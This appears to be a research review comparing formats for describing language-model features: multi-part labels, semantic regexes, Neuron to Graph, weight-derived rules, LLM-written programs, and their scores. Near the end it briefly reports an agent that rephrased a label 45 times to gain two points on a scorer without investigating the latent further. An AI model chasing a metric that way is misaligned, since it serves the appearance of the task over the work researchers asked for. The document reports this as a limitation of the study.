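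The researchers tested descriptions of triggers by having a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. A description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. They tested descriptions of effects by steering the model with the feature and with two random features, then having a judge model pick the set of outputs that matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. For latents in Gemma 2 2B's main stream of activity, the judge picked the right set for 49.2% of the descriptions based on activating texts and 56.5% of those based on the multiplication. Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the test of triggers.

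Combining the sources gave the best results overall. For Gemma 2, two forms of combination improved on the best single source by 6% to 10% on both tests. In the first, Gur-Arieh and colleagues placed the finished descriptions side by side, as separate fields. In the second, the explainer received all the raw evidence and wrote one description from it. Since the second form also did well, at least part of the benefit comes from the additional evidence and doesn't require several parts. A third form, in which a language model summarised the finished descriptions, did worse on every comparison. A summary can leave out information from the descriptions, whereas an explainer with the raw evidence can find a connection such as "trade war".

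Separate fields for triggers and effects are most useful when the two have no connection. One latent in Gemma 2 2B raises the probability of words starting with R, but the tokens it is active on have nothing obvious in common. An explainer limited to one sentence will probably invent a theme for those tokens. With two fields, it could write "no clear pattern" under triggers and "next tokens that start with R" under effects.

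Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, fill both fields without any texts or any language model to write descriptions. Let $u$ be a latent's encoder direction and $v$ its decoder direction. The model has an input vector for every token in its vocabulary, stored as the rows of a matrix $W_E$, and an output vector for every token, stored as the columns of a matrix $W_U$. The two products

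$$W_E\,u \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_U^{\top}\,\mathrm{Norm}(v)$$

therefore contain one number per token. The first shows which input tokens push the latent towards being active, and the second shows which next tokens it makes more likely. "Norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before its final multiplication. In place of a sentence, the reader gets the ten tokens with the highest numbers. For one latent in Gemma 2 9B, these include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

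Ten tokens are informative only if they belong together. Liu and Deng require them to be similar in spelling and in the model's own representation, and the latent's effect to be concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models met these criteria for output tokens. This share depends on the thresholds, which Liu and Deng set at the median values of a layer two thirds of the way through the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, hardly any latents in early layers met the criteria for output tokens, but more than half did in the last layer. The pattern was reversed for input tokens, with hardly any latents meeting the criteria after the first third of the model. A form with fields for both input and output tokens would therefore often have at least one field empty, and which one would depend largely on the layer.

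The researchers checked the output lists by removing 100 latents per layer, one at a time, on the text that activated each most strongly. Removing a latent changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for latents of similar size that had failed the criteria. So later layers do not cancel the effect predicted from the weights, at least on these texts.

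A latent can also affect attention, the mechanism by which one token in a language model draws information from earlier ones. No list of tokens would show this effect. Liu and Deng calculate from the weights whether a latent changes which earlier tokens its own token attends to in the next layer, and whether it changes how strongly later tokens attend to its token. A complete description might need a field for this effect, but an explainer could not fill it in from activating texts or promoted tokens.

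### How many parts are worth having

None of these methods penalizes long descriptions. PRISM produces five labels but doesn't limit the length of each. Its instructions forbid lists of the highlighted words, yet one label for GPT-2 XL begins "Rope access, locations in Arkansas, educational courses, probation terms, Nigerian aid" and continues in the same way. In *NeuronScope* the number of explanations depends on how the statements cluster, and in *SAGE* it depends on how many hypotheses survive. Both favor revisions that fit better, regardless of length. Separate fields for triggers and effects limit the number of parts, and Liu and Deng's lists always have ten tokens.

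Testing on new texts removes parts that fit only the original examples, but it doesn't penalise a list of 20 concepts if all of them are real. For that, a score has to count the length itself. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes a way to do this for SAEs: *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures conciseness as the number of bits needed to describe the latents. The same idea can be applied to the parts of one feature's description. A reader who wants to record exactly where a feature of density $p$ is active saves about $\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}$ bits for each activation that the description already predicts. If a word costs 10 bits, a new part of $w$ words that makes no wrong predictions is worth adding when the number $m$ of further activations it predicts satisfies

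$$m\,\log_2\frac{1-p}{p} > 10\,w.$$

For a feature active on 0.1% of tokens, each further activation that a description predicts saves about 10 bits, so a five-word part saves more bits than it takes to state once it predicts more than five of these. In a collection of a million tokens, where the feature has about 1,000 activations, this rule excludes only very rare concepts, and in a collection ten times larger it admits concepts ten times rarer. The rule therefore identifies informative parts, but it accepts longer lists as the amount of text grows, so how much a person can reasonably read has to be decided separately.

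That limit is easy to reach. If 50 latents are active at one token, a reader who wants to know what they all represent has to read 250 words with five-word labels, or more than 7,000 if each description is as long as the 145-word example from *NeuronScope*. Wording can also make a description hard to read. One from *SAGE* begins with the short but difficult phrase "m-final subword detector (case-/domain-agnostic) with vowel+m hierarchy".

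Long descriptions can also hide a simple pattern. In an informal experiment, an AI agent described 50 latents of Gemma 2 2B, and three of the descriptions were correct but impractical. One used 89 words to list markers for days of the week and time ranges, although the latent simply responded to times and dates in formal event announcements.

Descriptions in several parts also take more computing. In 2024, EleutherAI estimated that single labels for 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 as the explainer, or less than a tenth of a cent each. PRISM took about nine minutes per feature on one high-end graphics processor. At that speed, one processor would need more than five years to describe the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. In *SAGE*, each turn of testing used about 26,500 tokens. Such methods are better suited to the few dozen features that matter in a particular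 investigation than to labelling a whole model, although cheaper language models will make them practical for more features.

A description in parts would be easier to use if it listed them in order of how many activations each one adds. If cat faces and car fronts each account for half of the activations of the neuron that responds to both, the first label has a recall of 50% and the two together have 100%, so a reader can see that the list is complete. For another neuron, each new part might add only three or four percentage points. A reader would then know after a few parts that the list covers only a small share of the neuron's activity. The slow rise would also be a reason to look for a property that the items share before adding more.

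## Descriptions in a formal language or as programs

Lists and fields still consist of English phrases, which are often vague. After auditing GPT-2 XL's labels, Huang and colleagues were more optimistic about formal languages, such as programming languages, whose expressions have fixed meanings. Like English, a formal language can't give every pattern a short description, but it can define what a description covers. If a computer can run the description, researchers can test it on as much text as they like.

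### Semantic regexes

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, a paper presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, extended regular expressions, or regexes, from exact strings to meanings. They looked through thousands of features on Neuronpedia by hand and added components to their language as they found recurring patterns, until it could describe every feature they examined. Three components match text:

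| Component | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | the exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | members of the category, such as "red" and "blue" |

Components written one after another match a sequence, a vertical bar means "or", and a question mark makes a component optional. For example, `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches both "a red rose" and "a daisy". A context modifier restricts an expression to a topic, so `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches "blue" in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies". The language has no component for "not", so it cannot directly express a rule with exceptions, such as words that start with S except "short".

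### One feature in three notations

The neuron that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" has a good label in English:

> "stop" after "don't" or "can't"

As a semantic regex, the label becomes:

```
([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol can't:])[:symbol stop:]
```

A short Python program can also describe the neuron. It takes the list of words in a text and a position `i`, and returns the predicted activation at that position:

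```python
def activation(words, i):
    if i > 0 and words[i] == "stop" and words[i-1] in ["don't", "can't"]:
        return 1.0
    return 0.0
```

The English label leaves open whether "after" means immediately after, so a reader can't tell whether to expect an activation in "don't ever stop". The semantic regex excludes this case, because the parts of a sequence must be adjacent. Neither description specifies whether a capitalized "Stop" counts. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that their language doesn't specify this. Their explainer sometimes wrote only `[:symbol fruit:]` and sometimes added `[:symbol Fruit:]` as an alternative.

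The semantic regex also matches the whole phrase "don't stop", without indicating that the neuron is active only at the end. Similarly, in an example the researchers gave their explainer, the expression matches all of "three times the rate", although only "the" was highlighted.

The program leaves none of these questions open. It returns 1 at "stop" in "we can't stop now" and 0 at every other word. But it also returns 0 throughout "Don't stop", because of the capital D, and throughout "don't stop!" if the exclamation mark is still attached to the word. The program's writer probably didn't intend either result. A program gives an answer for every text, including texts its writer had no evidence about, so an exact description can still be wrong. Its mistakes are easy to find, though, because anyone can run the program and compare its output with the neuron's real values.

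Semantic regexes also cannot express activation strength. An English label could include "more strongly after 'don't'", and a program could return 0.9 after "don't" and 0.6 otherwise. The explainer for semantic regexes would have no basis for this distinction anyway, because it receives ten texts with the tokens above 30% of the feature's maximum highlighted, but not their values. To describe a feature whose meaning changes with activation strength, a researcher would need several expressions and a separate record of the range each one covers.

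### Semantic regexes compared with sentences

Boggust and colleagues compared semantic regexes with sentences on 100 SAE latents from each layer of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. For Gemma, they used two sets of SAEs, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents per layer. GPT-4o mini wrote and scored all the descriptions. They generated sentences with two methods, one that followed Bills and colleagues and gave the model five texts with the activation at each token, and one that followed Paulo and colleagues and gave it 20 texts with the active tokens marked. The second method produced better sentences, and the table compares its average scores with those of the regexes, using the smaller SAEs for Gemma.

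| Score | GPT-2, sentences | GPT-2, regexes | Gemma 2, sentences | Gemma 2, regexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Detection | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Responsiveness | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Purity | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Faithfulness | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

Clarity measures whether texts written from the description activate the feature more than random texts do. For responsiveness and purity, a judge rates how well texts match the description. Responsiveness measures how well these ratings rank the texts by the feature's activity, and purity measures how well they pick out the texts that activate it. Faithfulness measures whether the description fits the text the model writes when researchers steer it with the feature.

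The researchers conclude that the regexes are as accurate as sentences, but their results support this only in part. They ran non-inferiority tests, which check whether the data rule out a loss larger than a chosen margin, here 5%. The regexes passed in five of 18 comparisons: clarity for all three sets of SAEs, detection for GPT-2 Small, and responsiveness for the larger Gemma SAEs. They did not pass on fuzzing, purity or faithfulness for any set. Failing such a test doesn't by itself show that a method is worse, but with more than 1,000 latents per model, the gaps in purity are far too large to be chance. The regexes did better than the method with five texts on clarity for all three sets, and on detection, fuzzing and responsiveness for GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma SAEs.

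Clarity, like generative accuracy in *SAGE*, favours narrow descriptions. The regexes did worse on the other scores, which mostly depend on recognising activating texts. The notation may not be the only reason, since the regex explainer received ten texts, half as many as the better sentence method. Both the explainer and the scorer also had to learn the language from a short definition and a few examples.

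The researchers report that these models made grammatical errors, such as misreading what a component means. A more capable model, GPT-4o, did not close the gap. On 520 latents from GPT-2 Small, it raised the purity of the regexes from 0.68 to 0.74 and that of the sentences from 0.81 to 0.86. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, so repeating the experiment with current ones would better test the notation itself.

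### Length and consistency

The regexes had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for the better sentences, which were based on 20 texts, and 55 for those based on five. For one latent, a sentence describing the sequence 54 as a "year, time, or numeric reference frequently associated with events" became `[:symbol 54:]`.

Much of this reduction in length doesn't require a formal language, though. "The number 54" has 13 characters, as many as the regex. In another example from Boggust and colleagues, a sentence about verbs "that denote the act of covering or reporting events" became `@{:context journalism:}[:lexeme cover:]`. The phrase "forms of 'cover' in journalism" has the same meaning and is nine characters shorter than the notation. The notation does make it harder for an explainer to add remarks about what a word is often used for.

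Semantic regexes were also more consistent than sentences. The researchers took five latents per layer of GPT-2 Small and generated five descriptions of each from different samples of its activating texts. The regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for sentences based on five texts and 0% for sentences based on 20. This consistency helps with finding duplicates. For example, two latents in different layers of Gemma 2 2B were active on "Advertisement", and both had the regex `[:symbol Advertisement:]`, while their sentences were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers". But exact matching exaggerates the disagreement between long sentences, which can mean the same thing in different words. Features that share a description can also differ, as did the many latents that people had labelled "plural nouns".

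A formal notation also makes it possible to count the components of a description. In a sample of 1,000 latents per layer, the average number rose with depth, and categories became more common relative to particular words. Boggust and colleagues take this as evidence that later layers have more complex features. But some of the rise could reflect worse descriptions, because an explainer that fails to find the common element may produce a long list of alternatives instead.

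### What readers made of semantic regexes

Huang et al. had worried that people would need special training to read a formal language. Boggust et al. tested this with 24 colleagues who worked with language models. They chose 12 latents from GPT-2 Small that had accurate descriptions in both formats. Each participant saw three sentences and three semantic regexes, each describing a different latent. For each description, they wrote three phrases that should activate the latent and one that almost fit the description but should not activate it. The researchers subtracted the activation on the fourth phrase from the highest activation on the first three. A large difference means the participant could distinguish phrases that activate the latent from ones that almost fit its description.

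The regexes matched or outperformed the sentences on nine of the 12 latents. This is weak evidence, because if every latent were equally likely to favour either format, the regexes would lead on at least nine about 7% of the time. About six people worked from each description.

The phrases participants wrote are more informative. One latent was active on "expected to" and its variants. The sentence describing it added that the phrase often indicates anticipation, so one participant wrote "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss that should not activate the latent. It activated the latent strongly. The regex, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, did not include the remark about anticipation. For a latent active on times followed by "p.m.", everyone who saw the regex `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` included "p.m." in their phrases, but one participant who saw the sentence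 thought any evening time would activate the latent.

Sentence descriptions did substantially better for two latents. One was active on days of the week within full sentences. Many participants who saw `[:field days of the week:]` wrote just "Monday", which activated the latent only slightly. The sentence description mentioned days "indicating specific events" and led people to write longer phrases.

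Participants needed only a short explanation and one example, and they asked more questions about the sentences than about the regexes. This partly answers the worry about training, at least for people who already work with language models. The study doesn't show that the advantage comes from formality, because its sentences were long. To test this, a third group could have read short phrases such as "forms of 'expect' followed by 'to'".

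### Where semantic regexes fail

Short expressions can mislead. A latent active on the names of famous musicians, such as Taylor Swift, had the description `[:field musician:]`, which wrongly suggests that it is active on "guitarist". "Names of famous musicians" would have been a better label. The explainer could have written that phrase inside a field, but it had instructions to find the simplest expression.

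The language is also little help in describing features that respond to many unrelated things. For one such feature, the explainer listed alternatives including "by", an opening bracket, "last", "then" and an arrow, all within the context "syntax". The expression is valid in the language, but a reader learns from it only that the explainer found no theme.

A more basic problem is that only part of the language is formal. A computer can check a symbol by comparing strings and most lexemes with a dictionary of word forms, but a person or a language model has to interpret every field and context. Whether "mauve skies" matches `[:field color:]` depends on what counts as a colour, and whether a passage about a school election has the context "politics" is a matter of judgement. The brackets show how the parts of a description fit together, but the words inside them are still English and can be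 as vague as "related to".

### Lookup tables and graphs

A lookup table needs no interpreter. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) built two kinds as baselines for their own method. The first stores each token that appears in ten sample texts, along with the neuron's highest activation on that token. For the "don't stop" neuron, this table would contain a high value for "stop", so it would wrongly predict an activation on "bus stop". The second stores each token together with the five tokens before it, so it would recognise "don't stop" only if the words before that phrase also matched a sample text.

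Neuron to Graph finds how much context each activation requires. It starts from the token with the strongest activation in a text and keeps only as much of the preceding text as the neuron needs to reach half of that activation. It then replaces the remaining tokens one at a time with a meaningless padding token to see which ones matter. It uses a small language model to generate substitutes for the important tokens and keeps those that preserve at least half of the neuron's earlier activation. For example, given a text that contains "don't stop", it might find that the neuron also activates on "can't stop".

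The results form a tree that the computer uses to check the text backwards. It looks for the current token, such as "stop", at the top of the tree, and then for an earlier token, such as "don't" or "can't", on one of the branches. Each complete path ends in a number, which is the neuron's activation on that example as a share of its maximum. The prediction is the highest number on any matching path, or 0 if no path matches.

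Foote and colleagues applied the method to all 18,432 neurons of a small six-layer model, whose design makes neurons less polysemantic than usual. This took about 48 hours, or nine seconds per neuron, on one modest graphics processor. They tested each description on ten further texts and counted the neuron as active when its activation exceeded half of its maximum.

| Description | Precision, layer 1 | Recall, layer 1 | F1, layer 1 | F1, layer 6 |
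|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of single tokens | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Table with five earlier tokens | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Neuron to Graph | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.37 |

The graphs did best in every layer, but they were much less accurate in later layers. Neurons there tended to respond to concepts that many different words can express, and ten texts contain only a few of those words. The test was also easy in some respects, since all 20 texts were among those that activated the neuron most strongly. The scores therefore don't cover its weaker activations.

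Because the graphs have a fixed structure, researchers can search them. Foote and colleagues looked for graphs in which the same token appeared both as context and as the activating token, and found a neuron that was active on unrelated tokens as long as they were part of a repeated sequence. They also found 60 pairs of neurons whose graphs were at least 90% alike. The first neuron's graph is only a collection of particular repetitions, though, and a person had to recognise what they had in common. A program could express the rule directly by checking whether the current token and the one before it had already appeared together, and it would then work for words that were in none of the samples.

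### Graphs for SAE latents

Gao and colleagues described SAE latents with token patterns, which they generated with an improved version of Neuron to Graph using up to 16 activations of each latent. They chose this method because measuring precision with GPT-4 as the simulator was extremely expensive. The descriptions varied widely in quality. One had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

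Before putting the predicted values into GPT-2 Small in place of the real ones, the researchers multiplied each latent's predictions by a constant. If $s$ is the predicted value and $a$ the real one, the constant that minimises the average squared error $\mathbb{E}[(a-cs)^2]$ is

$$c=\frac{\mathbb{E}[sa]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}.$$

The model then predicted text better than would be possible using only pairs of adjacent tokens. The result improved with larger and sparser SAEs. The test is demanding because it combines the errors in all the descriptions with those of the SAE itself, but the baseline is weak. Gao and colleagues say that the method captures only very simple patterns, and they hoped for more expressive descriptions that would still take little compute to run.

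### Rules read from a model's weights

All the methods described so far start from texts that activate a feature. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) start from the model's weights instead. They trained an SAE on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 Small and described its latents by rules. One such rule is that a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English" as the next word.

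To find a rule for an output latent with direction $u$, they take two latents from the head's input. Latent $q$ is active at the current token and latent $k$ at an earlier one. If $d_q$ and $d_k$ are their directions and $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the head's weight matrices, the researchers calculate

$$d_q^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,d_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad d_k^{\top}W_V^{\top}u.$$

The first number measures how strongly the current token attends to the earlier one, and the second shows whether this raises the output latent. If both are positive, the rule predicts that the output latent is active whenever $k$ occurs before $q$. For one first-layer latent, a single rule of this kind, "If" followed later by "then", explained most of the behaviour.

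The weights also contain exceptions, which an explainer would probably never see in a set of activating texts. Another latent seemed to be active at the end of web addresses, following the rule "://" and then "com". But when "twitter" appeared in the text, it drew attention away from "://" and suppressed the latent. The researchers confirmed the general pattern by adding one to four copies of such distracting words to texts, and activations fell as the number of copies rose. Exceptions seem to be common, although the paper's figures for the share of latents with one range from over a quarter to a majority. Some latents also depended on counts. One tended to be more active when "games" had appeared several times.

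Friedman and colleagues report that around 100 rules describe a majority of the latents well. They tested the rules on equal numbers of strongly activating and inactive texts, which favours broad descriptions. Later layers needed more rules, and the rules still fitted less well.

A list of 100 rules is exact but long. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, specifying two tokens takes about 31 bits, so 100 pairs of tokens take about 3,000 bits, or 20 times as many as a 15-word label. Beyond the first layer, the rules also refer to other latents, which need descriptions of their own.

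### Programs written by language models

Language models can now write the programs. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write a Python program for each of the 1,664 attention heads in four language models. Each prompt summarized which tokens the head attended to in some simple children's stories. The program had to predict, from the text alone, a table $\hat A$ with the share of attention that each token gives to every other token. The researchers ran the program, showed Claude examples of the program's best and worst predictions, and asked for one revision. The whole project cost about $150, or nine cents per head.

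They compared the predicted table with the real one, $A$, by

$$\text{IoU}(A,\hat A)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})},$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the two never overlap. Suppose a token gives 90% of its attention to the first token in the text and 10% to itself. A program that gives everything to the first token then scores 0.9/1.1, or 0.82.

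The programs that Claude wrote for particular heads were often poor, with an average score of 0.46 for GPT-2 Small. Hayes and colleagues then tried every program on every head and kept the best fit for each head, which raised the average to 0.61. The best program had been written for a different head in 95.8% of cases. In TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), the average rose from 0.28 to 0.67, and the best program came from a different head 99.9% of the time. Elsewhere the paper gives higher averages for the best programs, 0.69 for GPT-2 and 0.74 for TinyLlama. Python could evidently express a better description of most heads than the one Claude had found, so an explainer's first attempt is a poor guide to what a format can express.

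Many of the high-scoring programs are simple. A large share of GPT-2's heads attend mainly to the first token, which is common when a head has nothing to contribute. A high score for such a head is weak evidence that programs can describe more complicated behaviour.

The researchers also replaced the heads' real attention with the programs' output, starting with the heads the programs matched best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16%. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B, replacing heads did less damage than removing the same heads at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the effects of replacement and removal were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads were affected.

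On question-answering benchmarks, the models kept most of their accuracy with 30% to 40% of heads replaced by programs. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs almost completely capture what these heads do. But removing the heads altogether gave nearly the same accuracy until about half of them were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama, so the benchmarks can't show what the programs capture in those heads. The evidence is better for the heads replaced after that point, where replacing heads with programs preserved more accuracy than removing them.

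An attention program also describes only part of what a head does, because it predicts which tokens the head draws information from but not what information it takes. A program for a neuron or an SAE latent would have a simpler output, one number per token, but would often have to recognise concepts in the text. Such a program can work well for latents that respond to exact wording, as when language models turned the descriptions of SAE latents into nearly perfect regular expressions.

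### Programs that fit without explaining

A description written as a program takes almost no compute to test. A simulator has to process the description again for every text, while researchers can run a program on millions of tokens and find rare mistakes that a sample of 100 texts would miss. Because a program can return numbers, they can also put its predictions back into the model and see what the predictions get wrong.

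Despite these advantages, programs can be hard to write and understand when a feature responds to a concept. A program for "colours" needs a list of colour words, and someone has to decide whether "mauve" and "salmon" belong on it. The list would be less vague than `[:field color:]` but much longer, and "salmon" would need another rule to exclude the fish. With enough such rules, a program can fit a feature very well, but its reader can no longer tell what the rules have in common. Testing the program on new texts wouldn't reveal this problem, since every rule might be correct.

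A limit on length is not enough to prevent this, because a short program can call a long one. The shortest perfect program for any neuron runs the language model and returns the neuron's value. It takes one or two lines and explains nothing. The programs of Hayes and colleagues could call spaCy, a software library that uses trained models to analyse grammar, so some of them may depend on another network that the reader doesn't understand either. A meaningful limit on length would also have to specify which functions a program may use.

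Researchers can test directly whether people understand a program by having them read it and predict what it will return for new texts. Boggust and colleagues had participants do something similar with semantic regexes. Hayes and colleagues measured only how well their programs fitted and how well the models worked with them.

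## Whether the sentence, the feature or the score sets the limit

Lists, formal languages and programs are worth the extra effort only if the one-sentence format is what makes labels inaccurate. The argument that it is has three premises:

1. One-sentence labels predict activations poorly.
2. Better explainers don't make them much more accurate.
3. Richer formats do.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Suppose a feature responds to 20 unrelated things. Every explainer would write a poor one-sentence label for it, and a list of the 20 things would describe it well, but the labels would be poor because of the feature, not the sentence format. Each premise also depends on the scores. If a test gives good labels low scores, better explainers will seem to make no difference.

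### How inaccurate labels are

In the audit of GPT-2 XL, labels from the top 0.6% had an average F1 score of only 0.56. Newer labels have problems too. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the labels that Delphi produced for 50 latents of Gemma 2 2B using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. They rejected 19 (38%). Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input although the latent seemed to be about the model's next token, two were false, and three were hard to read.

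Labels are often wrong, but many of the rejected ones had a good alternative that fit in a sentence. Delphi described one latent as detecting "short substrings", but it was active on tokens that end in "u". Another latent seemed to promote words related to applications. That description is also short enough, but Delphi doesn't show its explainer the tokens that a latent promotes.

### Better explainers

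*SAEExplainer*, published in June 2026, is evidence against the premise about explainers. It compares Neuronpedia's default labels, which GPT-4o mini wrote, with labels from two stronger models and from an explainer the researchers trained. The table shows generative accuracy, the measure used in *SAGE*, averaged over two layers of each subject model.

| Explainer | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
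|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 24% | 31% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 51% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 53% | 32% |
| Trained explainer | 50% | 55% | 40% |

All four explainers wrote short English descriptions, so the gains did not require a new format. The gains were not uniform, since GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o mini on Gemma 2 27B.

The trained explainer is a copy of the subject model. The researchers insert a latent's decoder direction into the copy's activity at a placeholder in the prompt, and first train it to reproduce Neuronpedia's labels. It then writes several candidate labels for each new latent, and another model writes a set of texts $T(e)$ from each candidate $e$. The researchers run these texts through the subject model and give the candidate the score

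$$s(e)=\max_{t\in T(e)} a(t),$$

where $a(t)$ is the latent's activation on text $t$. They train the explainer to prefer candidates with high scores, then repeat the procedure with the improved explainer.

After its initial training, the explainer labelled one latent "HTML tags and their attributes", and none of the texts written from that label activated the latent enough to count. After two rounds of training on activations, the label described the tags for superscript, and all of the texts written from it succeeded. "HTML tags for superscript" is shorter than the original label, so a short English phrase could describe this latent all along. Similarly, GPT-5 had labelled the latent for "Hates" in film titles as third-person singular verbs, and a text written from that label did not activate it at all. A text written from the new label reached an activation of 12.4, about four times the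 highest Neuronpedia had on record.

But that text contained three invented titles with "Hates", and the score counts only the highest activation. A label that names one of a latent's five triggers can therefore get the full score. A high score also doesn't show that the label is narrow enough. A text with the title "She Loves Paris" would show whether the latent responds only to "Hates" or to any verb in a film title. Some of the new labels are also much longer than the old ones. One for the programming language Dart has 30 words, while the default label has 11, so extra length may account for part of the gain.

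In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) also trained models to write labels from decoder directions, but without any reward for activating the latent. They used up to 48,000 Neuronpedia labels that a language model had judged reliable. For latents not seen in training, their largest model's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's 52% of the time, up from 1.6% before training. Agreement cannot show that the new labels are better, because a label that corrects Neuronpedia's may count as a disagreement.

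The evidence for better labels comes from a few selected examples. Neuronpedia had labelled one latent "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model labelled it "forever", the word on which it was consistently most active. For a latent active on words like "guarana" and "gucci", the trained model wrote "gu- prefix", but Neuronpedia's label, "Gu followed by letters or syllables", already identified the trigger. A third new label, "lively atmosphere", was still too abstract, because the latent was most active on the word "lively" even in texts about debates. These examples show that explainers sometimes miss good short labels, but they don't show how often this happens.

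### An agent and human experts

Parkhamchuk and Payne found no gain from a more thorough explainer. They built an agent that could examine weak activations, steer the model, score and revise its own labels, and write texts to test a hypothesis. For a latent about recorded evidence, for example, the agent wrote sentences about music videos to check whether the word "video" alone activated it. They compared the agent on 27 latents with Delphi and with human interpretability experts, who used Neuronpedia, tested their own prompts and steered the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the agent, wrote Delphi's labels and scored all the results.

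| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The post's summary compares 58% for the experts with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the experts' figure is for detection alone and the other two are averages over all three tests. The experts did worse either way. The agent and Delphi each had the best label for 13 latents, and the experts for one.

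The researchers take this as weak evidence that the scores have a ceiling, possibly set by the latents themselves. They report that the best of the three labels averaged 92% for latents with one dominant trigger word but only 77% for those with the most varied triggers, though each group had only five latents. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi, so neither had reached a ceiling. Some of the script's lead may be luck, as with the best of PRISM's five labels.

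The experts' low scores are weak evidence of how good a label can be, because the experts were trying to cover edge cases and effects on the output rather than write for the scorer. For one latent, Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection, while the experts' label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Since Delphi's label was almost always right, nearly all the activating texts must have contained "so far", which the experts' label covers too. The extra phrases could lower the score this much only if they appeared in most of the inactive texts, which is very unlikely, so the scorer probably misapplied the longer label. Another expert label scored 30.5%, well below the 50% expected from a label with no information, although it had done well when the researchers tested it by hand.

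The scores also influenced the agent. In one run it rephrased a label 45 times to gain two percentage points, without investigating the latent further. It rarely used steering, which does not improve detection or fuzzing scores. The study therefore shows only that more investigation by a small model does not raise these scores. More investigation may still produce better labels, and in several cases the researchers preferred the agent's label to Delphi's.

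### Gains from richer formats

The evidence that richer formats describe features better than single sentences is mixed. PRISM's average label and semantic regexes did little or no better than single sentences. Oikarinen and Weng's weighted sums of concepts fit neurons much better than single labels, because they include how strongly each concept activates a neuron. Much of the improvement that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found came from additional evidence and did not require a multi-part description.

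### Neurons with one main job

The features could also set the limit if most of them combined unrelated things, but Cammarata's estimates suggest that they don't. He thinks about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. For comparison, he says the OpenAI project he started in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

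Deciding what counts as a neuron's main job takes judgement, especially when weak activations are included. One neuron activates strongly for the Titanic, and its weak activations include other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Looking only at strong activations in small samples, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

A neuron can also have one main function by this standard and still be hard to label. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who watched the neuron develop during training can see the connection, but a reader given only the label "iy" would not predict an activation on "do it yourself". A sentence could list all three, but a neuron that detected many such related phrases would need a long list.

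Tigges and colleagues use a more formal measure. They trace which neurons cause each activation and which later neurons it affects, then group activations with similar circuits into modes. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. They also replaced strong activations with values simulated from short descriptions. This repaired 73% of the damage from removing a neuron, counting only the damage that a simulation could repair.

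These results cover only activations above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd, which leaves out about 94% of its values. Tigges and colleagues argue that weak activations matter little, because setting the weakest 92.2% at each token to zero increased the model's loss, its prediction error, by only 2.9%. But that model may be unusual. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 other open models had to keep to limit the increase to the same 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons at each token and the largest 21.5%, compared with 7.8% in the original experiment. In such models, descriptions of only the strongest activations probably leave out more of what neurons do.

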